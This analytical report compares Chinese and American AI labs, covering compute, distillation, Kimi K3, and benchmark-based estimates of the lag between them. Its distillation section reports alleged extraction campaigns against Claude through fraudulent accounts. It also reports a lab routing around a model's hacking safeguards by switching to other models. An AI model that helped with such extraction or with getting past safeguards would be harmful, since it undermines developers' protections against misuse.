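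The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, which should suit Huawei's chips better because it consists mostly of generating answers. DeepSeek's update to V4-Flash at the end of July shows how much that kind of training can add. DeepSeek kept the small model's design and size the same but did further post-training, and reported that it then substantially outperformed the preview of V4-Pro on several agent and coding tests.

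### Serving users

Chow and Chen reported in April, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, that V4 ran on Huawei's Ascend 950 from the day of its release. They also reported DeepSeek's warning that it could serve only a limited number of requests until Huawei shipped large 950PR systems in the second half of the year. In December, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial traffic for a newer model, V4.1 Flash.

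Moonshot also lacked compute, and had to stop taking new subscriptions after K3's launch, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters, twice as many as V4-Pro, and the company recommends running the model on at least 64 linked accelerators. Because K3 is so demanding to run, Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, more than four times V4-Pro's price at launch. Unlike R1, K3 did not sell as a cheap substitute for American models.

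### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks about Huawei's chips come from a four-hour meeting with investors during DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, which closed in May 2026. The Low Down (2026) published a translation of part of the transcript and cautioned that Liang has not confirmed it. Bloomberg reported that Liang was frustrated that the confidential discussions had leaked, which suggests the document is at least partly genuine.

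In the published part, Liang described cost as a structural advantage over American companies: "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". That would explain how DeepSeek could keep a lead in efficiency even though it publishes its methods. It would also mean that the leaders could still make these savings if their own compute ran short. Liang saw no limit to the gains from scaling up language models, in China or America.

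Liang said Chinese labs trailed American ones in post-training mainly because they lacked high-quality data labelled by experts, rather than chips. He said American labs had started earlier, "with more capital and more cards", while Chinese labs had worked on it seriously for only half a year. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, he said, because the company could not afford to buy as much as its rivals, and more money or chips would not speed the work up much. He expected Chinese labs to largely solve the problem within a year.

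He also said that open-ended research needs very few chips because it depends on ideas. This agrees with Barnett's finding that many well-known innovations took little compute. It fits less well with the spending of MiniMax and Zhipu, where work other than final runs took more than three quarters of research compute. Both can be true if finding ideas takes little compute but testing them at scale takes a lot.

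The roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators that Liang mentioned are equivalent to 8,000 H100e if they are Ascend 950s, or 12,000 if they are 910Cs. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Cunningham's model suggests that the Huawei fleet could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if it ran mostly V4-Flash. DeepSeek's paying customers already use an estimated 3 to 10 trillion a day, not counting its free chat service, so serving them could take from about a fifth to nearly all of the fleet.

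That leaves little for training a bigger model. Cunningham estimates that a K3-sized run takes about 2.4 million chip-days on Ascend 950DTs, so 16,000 of these chips would need about five months for the final run alone, even if they served no users. If the final run uses a fifth of the programme's compute, the whole programme would take more than two years. Cunningham estimates that a mostly domestic programme on K3's scale would need 50,000 to 100,000 of the chips for much of a year. The cluster of 160,000 that DeepSeek reportedly plans in Inner Mongolia would be large enough, if Huawei can deliver it.

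## What followers gain from the leader's work

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan publish most of the engineering methods that save them compute, so a richer lab can use them too. Followers also save compute in ways the leader can't, because the leader went first. A follower knows that an ability is possible, can find out how the leader achieved it, and can train its own model on answers from the leader's model.

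### Repeating a known result

Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. When DeepMind unveiled it, outsiders knew only the outline of its design, but within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold. It used roughly half the training compute and scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs also produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

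Knowing that a method works spares a lab from testing ideas that would have failed, but rich labs benefit from this too. Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt the reasoning technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need about three months to train a model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

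Methods can also spread through hiring and theft. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that an algorithmic secret may be a single sentence, which a researcher can carry to a new employer. Toner, who runs a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, also lists thefts. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips.

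This traffic may not favour the labs that are behind. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies, but also from universities and smaller companies to OpenAI, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) describes a Silicon Valley custom of discussing the latest technical secrets with friends after work. Such gossip reaches other rich labs in the same city first. But Lambert thinks the open sharing among Chinese labs spreads a breakthrough faster.

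### How fast existing abilities get cheaper

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to measure how quickly other developers can match existing frontier models. It estimated that the training compute needed to reach an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025.

The method resembles the first of the two used on older models. The team took Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, it listed the models that reached that score with less compute than any model before them. It then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute needed for that score fell each year. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores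 with better data was 57-fold, which the team rounded to 60. As a check, it compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, a decline of roughly 40-fold a year.

One reader objected that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 were responsible for the result. Their developers had reportedly used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any competent model that matched them later would look like a great advance. The team removed both models and recalculated. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and the reader accepted that the objection was wrong.

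The reader's broader complaint about reliability is still valid. The rates for individual scores ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The highest is for a score that Grok 3 reached first, about a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less estimated compute. Training methods did not improve that much in a week. The figures also leave out most post-training compute and are based on reasoning models' scores at their highest effort, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. The team expects a rate of 20 times a year, with a range from 2 to 200. The reader forecast a fall of about 13 times in the following year for one score, so both sides agreed that the old threefold figure is too low for followers catching up.

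These rates are different from the rate of progress at the frontier, which is how much more capable the best model can become on a given amount of compute. Most estimates put frontier progress at severalfold a year. Catching up takes less compute because a follower can use the leader's model as a teacher, and because a first attempt is often wasteful.

Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and adds to it fourfold a year. If the compute needed for an existing ability falls 16-fold a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

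ln 10 / ln(16 × 4) ≈ 0.55 years,

or between six and seven months. At 60-fold it takes five months, and at threefold it takes 11. No rate brings the wait down to zero, because the decline starts only once the leader has reached the level.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match a large one's full set of probabilities for each next word. Outsiders who pay to use a closed model usually see only the text it produces, so *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes today's practice as training on synthetic data instead.

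*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways a follower can use a stronger model's outputs. The follower can ask the model for practice tasks and worked answers, collect its step-by-step reasoning, have it remove errors from other training data, or have it grade the follower's own model during reinforcement learning. In each case the stronger model runs on American chips, which leaves the follower's chips free for other work.

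The saving is easiest to see in reinforcement learning. Suppose a weak model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. It needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one useful example, while a teacher that succeeds half the time needs about two. After studying the teacher's answers, the weak model might succeed once in ten attempts, so it would need only a hundredth as many attempts to produce each useful example itself. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be (2026)* describes this head start on reasoning as the main benefit, but argues that it is far from the main source of Chinese progress.

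The best public test comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers written by R1. DeepSeek used only R1's text, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out, although Ho treats these models as distillation in the original sense, with access to R1's probabilities. Because it used only text, the test is a better guide to what a follower can get from a closed model.

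| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B trained on R1 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B trained on R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

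The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but did much worse on harder tests. Its 33.8% on GPQA, which has four choices per question, is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Even the 32-billion-parameter model, which does almost as much arithmetic per token as R1, scored nine points lower on GPQA. R1's 671 billion total parameters probably let it store more knowledge than any of the Qwen models.

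Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only by a factor of several on GPQA. Epoch AI found little evidence from wider sets of tests. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. An outsider would probably do worse, because OpenAI has full access to its own models.

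Based on this evidence, Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation saves several-fold but less than tenfold. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. The follower still has to build practice environments and run its own reinforcement learning, because a model needs to learn from its own mistakes as well as from good answers. Lambert thinks distillation matters less as reinforcement learning makes up more of post-training.

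### The accusations

In 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's service. Anthropic published the first detailed counts in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI also complained to Congress about DeepSeek in February, and Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot in September.

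The number of exchanges has grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and 12 million in two weeks to DeepSeek. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies for training. In September, three American security agencies named all three companies, along with MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, in a joint warning, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

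When the White House accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in April, the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in their accusations, since they compete with the labs they accuse, whose cheap open models hold down their prices. Anthropic also supports export controls, and in its February post it argued that Chinese progress depends in significant part on extracted abilities and so doesn't show that the controls have failed. Outsiders can't check its counts against the original logs. The agencies' warning is only partly independent, since Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes the two companies as leading champions of the investigation. Companies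 on the other side have interests too. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter in July defending distillation as a normal technique. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Meta uses distillation to train its own open models.

Even if the counts are right, they measure how much data the labs took, not how much it helped. CNAS argues that well-run companies would be unlikely to make this effort without some benefit, but the data are cheap. Ho estimates that MiniMax collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost at most $2.5 million at the $25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged in April. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, so even a small improvement would justify the expense. Still, 100 billion tokens is a lot for post-training, since DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to produce the Qwen models in the table.

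Measuring the gain from distillation directly would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS expects to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic reports that distillation brought significant gains in its own research, with fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but its September account gives no figures. Toner and Chan both told Congress that distillation helps but does not by itself explain how closely Chinese labs follow (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026).

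### What Kimi K3 owes to Claude

Moonshot's K3 is the hardest case to settle. Within a week of its release in July 2026, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled it from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that the allegation lacked evidence and pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs.

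Lambert wrote in Interconnects that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He had met the Kimi team in China, and he argued that K3 was too close to the best American models on too many tests to be the product of copying. Moonshot had scaled up its own design and was solving the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The compute estimates partly support Lambert. K3's larger training run and more efficient recipe are together about enough to explain how Moonshot kept pace, even without help from Claude. But the efficiency gain that Moonshot reports includes better data as well as better design, and some of that data could have come from Claude. Lambert also wrote two months before Anthropic published its larger count for Moonshot. At Ho's 10,000 tokens per exchange, 23 million exchanges come to 230 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the text in a large pre-training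 run but dozens of times what DeepSeek used on the Qwen models. Some of the exchanges may have come too late for K3, but they could have mattered a good deal for its coding and agent skills while adding little to its general knowledge.

### A shorter lag or a lead

Savings from copying apply only to abilities the leader already has. At the earlier illustrative rates, a threefold saving from distillation would shorten an 11-month lag to about six months, and a fivefold saving would shorten it to just over three. A tenfold saving would close the gap by the same calculation, but the saving disappears as the follower catches up, because the leader's answers are no longer better than its own.

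Lambert thinks followers can get past this limit. Student models sometimes outperform their teachers, and a lab that catches up cheaply may end up with a stronger model than one that spends heavily on inventing the next big technique. Ho also accepts that catching up makes it easier to overtake later. In both cases, the follower still needs something of its own to take the lead, such as a new method or a larger training run, and must pay the full cost of that itself. Copying can bring a lab close enough for a good idea to put it ahead, but most major ideas so far have come from the labs with the most compute.

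American companies have also begun to copy from Chinese models. The American start-up Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. If Chinese open models took the lead, American labs could learn from them more easily than Chinese labs can now learn from Claude, because anyone can download an open model.

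### If leading labs withhold their best models

A leader can keep its strongest model for its own use or for selected customers. Suppose distillation keeps a follower six months behind instead of 11. If the leader released each model eight months late, the follower could distil only from eight-month-old abilities, and its lag would grow to about eight months. A delay of under six months would have little effect, though this simple estimate ignores that a stronger teacher makes distillation work better. Extending the delay past 11 months would make no difference, because the follower could do as well without distilling. The leader would gain at most five months and lose months of sales from each model.

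Anthropic already withholds its Mythos models from the general public, and it reports no attempts to distil them. By the end of September, however, it was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried Fable 5, gave up because of the safeguards on that model's hacking skills, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model. This may explain how Z.ai matched Mythos without access to it. Withholding a model therefore achieves little if rival labs sell one nearly as good, and governments are now considering rules on who may use such models.

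Kratsios has argued that abilities gained through distillation may not last as American companies get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback if the supply of outputs ends. Independent labs would suffer most, because large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Liang's remark that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data suggests how much work it takes a small lab to produce its own. But Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open models are now good enough to act as teachers. Labs that lost access to Claude and GPT could still learn from Kimi K3, so withholding access would slow the strongest Chinese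 lab most directly, and would slow the others only to the extent that that lab fell behind.

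## Does the lead follow computing power? Benchmark gaps against compute gaps

If compute alone decided who leads, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by about 11 months at the illustrative growth rates. Most recent measurements put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. This seems to favour efficiency, but the size of the lag depends heavily on who measures it and how.

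### From test scores to months

Models rarely all take the same tests, so analysts first have to place them on one scale. The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI models, uses the simplest version. The chance that model i solves task j is

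p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

where θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j the task's difficulty. On the scale CAISI reports, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index works in a similar way, but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress. To calculate China's lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal.

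Measuring the lag only on the day the follower releases a model gives a shorter figure, because the lag then grows by a day every day until the follower's next release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, with no new leading Chinese model, the lag had grown to 93 days.

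All these lags are backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) contrasts them with the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If both sides improve at the same steady rate, the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal. If the leader has just jumped ahead or the follower is improving more slowly, the forward-looking gap is longer.

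### The record since 2023

Every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap began with GPT-4 in March 2023 and ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat it.

Several newer figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or eight index points, from January to May 2026. At 14 points a year, though, eight points is seven months of progress. The four-month figure is lower because Epoch AI generously counts an open model as having caught up with an older leader unless the leader is better by a statistically significant margin. If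 the open model must score higher than the leader, the lag is six months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working hours, that models can finish with a 50% success rate. The best closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models did, and the task length closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. Open models therefore lagged by 5.5 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4 months.

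CAISI's evaluations show longer lags. In November, CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model to date but still behind the leading American models. In spring 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind them, level with GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested it was about as good as models only two months old. In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, matched a general-purpose OpenAI model from the previous December and, in cybersecurity, an Anthropic model from February.

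The evidence from cybersecurity is mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. These averages don't show the large differences on the hardest tasks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control, the most severe outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

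| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, average since January | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
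| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task that open and closed models can finish | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 3 months |

### Six lags for one model

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, shows how much the method matters.

| Method | K3's lag |
|---|---|
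| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| The same index, lines fitted through each country's best models | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, on the day Moonshot published the weights | 3.1 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| The same index, fitted lines | 6.1 months |
| The same index, looking forward | 11 months |

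The third figure is Raschka's and the rest are scaling01's. Most of the spread comes from the choice of index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, weights its main index by hand and gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are commercially useful skills that Chinese labs train for heavily. K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

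Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks was similarly skewed. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but the list had no long-document or cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics.

The 11-month figure is an estimate of how long a Chinese model will take to match Claude Mythos Preview, counted from Anthropic's announcement of the model in April. It is longer than the backward-looking lag partly because Mythos scored well above the American trend. The 90% range is about nine to 14 months. That range does not include uncertainty about Mythos's own score, which scaling01 had to convert from Anthropic's version of the index.

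### Gaps open with each new method

A steady compute gap should produce a steady lag, but the lag has varied between four and 14 months. To explain this, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras. It argues that a frontier lab opens a gap at the start of each era with a new method, and that other labs then work out the method and close the gap.

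Cloutier and colleagues chose benchmarks to suit each era, ran most of the tests themselves, and scaled the scores so that the best in each era was 100. In the first era, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models closed that gap in July 2024. Seven weeks later OpenAI released o1-preview, which began the reasoning era. DeepSeek's R1 started only 12 points behind o1, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. The agent era began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed it 4.8 months later. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

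The cycle is easier to believe than the halving, which depends on only three cases and the starting point chosen for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Starting the third era with GPT-5.2 would make the decline from 8.5 months much smaller. The measure also tracks how long open models took to match the first model of an era, and by then the leaders had released newer ones. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 four days before K2.6 appeared, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after.

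In this account, the lag grows and shrinks depending on when new methods appear, but compute may still explain why the same few companies keep producing them.

### Converting months into compute

If effective compute grows 12-fold a year on both sides, a lag of m months corresponds to a gap of 12^(m/12) in effective compute. That is about 4.3-fold for a seven-month lag and 1.9-fold for a three-month lag. The companies' spending gap is about tenfold, which leaves a factor of 2.3 to explain if the lag is seven months and 5.4 if it is three.

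The result depends on how fast software improves. The table keeps compute growth at four times a year and varies the software rate.

| Lag | Software 2× a year | Software 3× a year | Software 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 6.4 | 16 |

The measured lags alone aren't enough to determine which side has the better methods. If Ho's best guess of tenfold software progress is right, a tenfold compute gap would produce a lag close to seven months, so a nine-month lag would mean that Chinese labs use their compute less efficiently than the leaders. If software progress is slow and the lag is only three months, Chinese labs would be about six times as efficient as the leaders.

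The tenfold figure is uncertain too. It compares Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic with those for MiniMax and Zhipu, and nobody has published comparable figures for Moonshot. The national gap is about sevenfold, which implies a lag of 9.4 months at the 12-fold rate. Including rented chips in China's total would shrink that gap further.

### What could fill the difference

Some of the missing factor is probably real efficiency that followers have and leaders don't. Ho guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving, which could explain all of the missing factor in the seven-month case. In the three-month case, the saving would have to be at the high end of that guess. The engineering methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish explain less, because the leaders can adopt them.

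Benchmark tuning could explain as much as distillation does. Labs can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public test, and a model trained on them scores higher than its general ability would predict. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trailed by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. At the 12-fold annual rate, a lag of eight to ten months corresponds to a five- to eightfold compute gap, so the lag on private tests is roughly what the national compute gap predicts.

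CAISI's results for V4 Pro show the same pattern within one model. On a public test of graduate-level science, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On abstract puzzles whose answers were not public, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 63%. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 60%. CAISI is an agency of one of the competing governments, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on the science test, which makes a faulty setup unlikely.

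Chinese labs, however, don't seem to exaggerate their results more than American labs do. SPAR (2026), a research programme's comparison of 194 pairs of scores, found that labs report results about five percentage points higher than independent testers get, with no significant difference between American and Chinese labs. But this comparison would not detect tuning, because a model tuned to a public test does well on it whoever runs the test.

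Unreleased models hide part of the American lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Mythos finished training 114 days before the release of Fable 5, a related model for the general public, assuming that training ended in mid-February. Adding 114 days to K3.1 Pro's three-month lag gives nearly seven months, or a factor of about 4. This is an upper estimate, because Moonshot also takes time to release a finished model.

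The indexes also don't account for what a model costs to run. scaling01 cites a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor as evidence that some of the American models K3 beat are about half its size, and adds that K3 uses its reasoning tokens less efficiently. A follower can get a higher score with a larger model or longer reasoning, but then it can serve fewer users with the same chips.

### American labs as a check

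American companies can all buy Nvidia's best chips, so comparing them removes the effect of export controls. Epoch AI's estimates for early and mid-2025 indicate that the company with the largest training runs was not in the lead, so compute does not decide everything.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
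| xAI Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
| DeepSeek V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 136.5 |
| Meta Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 129.8 |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |

Grok 3 took about ten times as much training compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored three points lower, partly because the tested version of Grok 3 answered without long reasoning, which Claude could use. Grok 4 did use long reasoning, and it roughly matched OpenAI's three-month-old o3. Within a month, GPT-5 passed Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, where older estimates had put the share at about a fifth. Epoch AI labels its figures for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for GPT-5 to have used more compute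 than Grok 4.

Meta failed in a different way, with chips to spare but a weaker training recipe. It is one of the five largest owners of AI chips, yet Llama 4 Scout used only about as much training compute as DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's updated V3, which like Scout answers without long reasoning, beat Scout by nearly seven points, or almost six months of frontier progress. Meta reportedly considered abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. A company with plenty of compute can try again after a failed generation, as Meta did with Muse Spark, released in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 155.1, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the month before.

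Anthropic is the best American example of a lab that rose with less compute. It spent less on compute than OpenAI in 2025 and, according to Cloutier and colleagues, never competed for the top of the reasoning-era leaderboards. It concentrated on making Claude a good coding agent, and has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since Claude Code's general release in May 2025. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's index scores rose by 18 points a year, even excluding Mythos, compared with 14 for OpenAI. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on the index that Raschka used.

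Anthropic overtook a richer rival, but its rise is only partly a case of overcoming limited compute. It already had far more compute than the Chinese start-ups in 2025, and it has raised its spending about fourfold a year. Tadepalli attributes much of its recent acceleration to research compute.

Google and Amazon are further evidence that owning chips does not guarantee a lead. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but by July 2026 its trend on the Artificial Analysis index had fallen behind those of the Chinese labs. It did better on Epoch AI's index, where its Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in late 2025. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was six months behind the frontier and three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both companies also sell computing power to others, so their chip totals overstate what their own model teams can use.

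Among companies with large budgets, a severalfold difference in compute is a poor predictor of how their models rank. The larger compute gap between the leading American labs and the Chinese start-ups has been harder to overcome. No Chinese model led Epoch AI's index from 2023 through 2025, although several outperformed American models that used far more compute.

### Widening or closing

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, has reason to talk up Chinese progress, but Epoch AI quotes him as saying, "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening." Ho, who cites the remark, expects little narrowing over the next two or three years and thinks the gap could grow as American companies finish data centres with millions of chips.

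Other observers see the gap closing. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that it had largely closed, according to *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (Caixin Global, 2026). After K3's launch, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks. Lambert predicted that K3 would bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since R1. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), McGuire called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model, but countered Moonshot's claim of parity with the British and American cybersecurity tests.

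The optimists tend to rely on the indexes that give the shortest lags. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models six points behind the leader, 54 to 60. In July, Moonshot's K3 scored 57 against the leader's 60, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch, second only to Claude Opus 5.5's 58, as the programmer Simon Willison reported. Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions of its index, so the drop from 57 to 55 does not mean that Moonshot's models got worse, and the point gaps are hard to compare over time.

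Extending current trends gives contradictory forecasts. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's fitted lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but on Epoch AI's index they never do. Mozilla's figures imply that open models would catch closed ones even sooner. Closed models can finish tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, but that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, a follower that improves faster by copying known methods may be unable to keep up that pace once it draws level.

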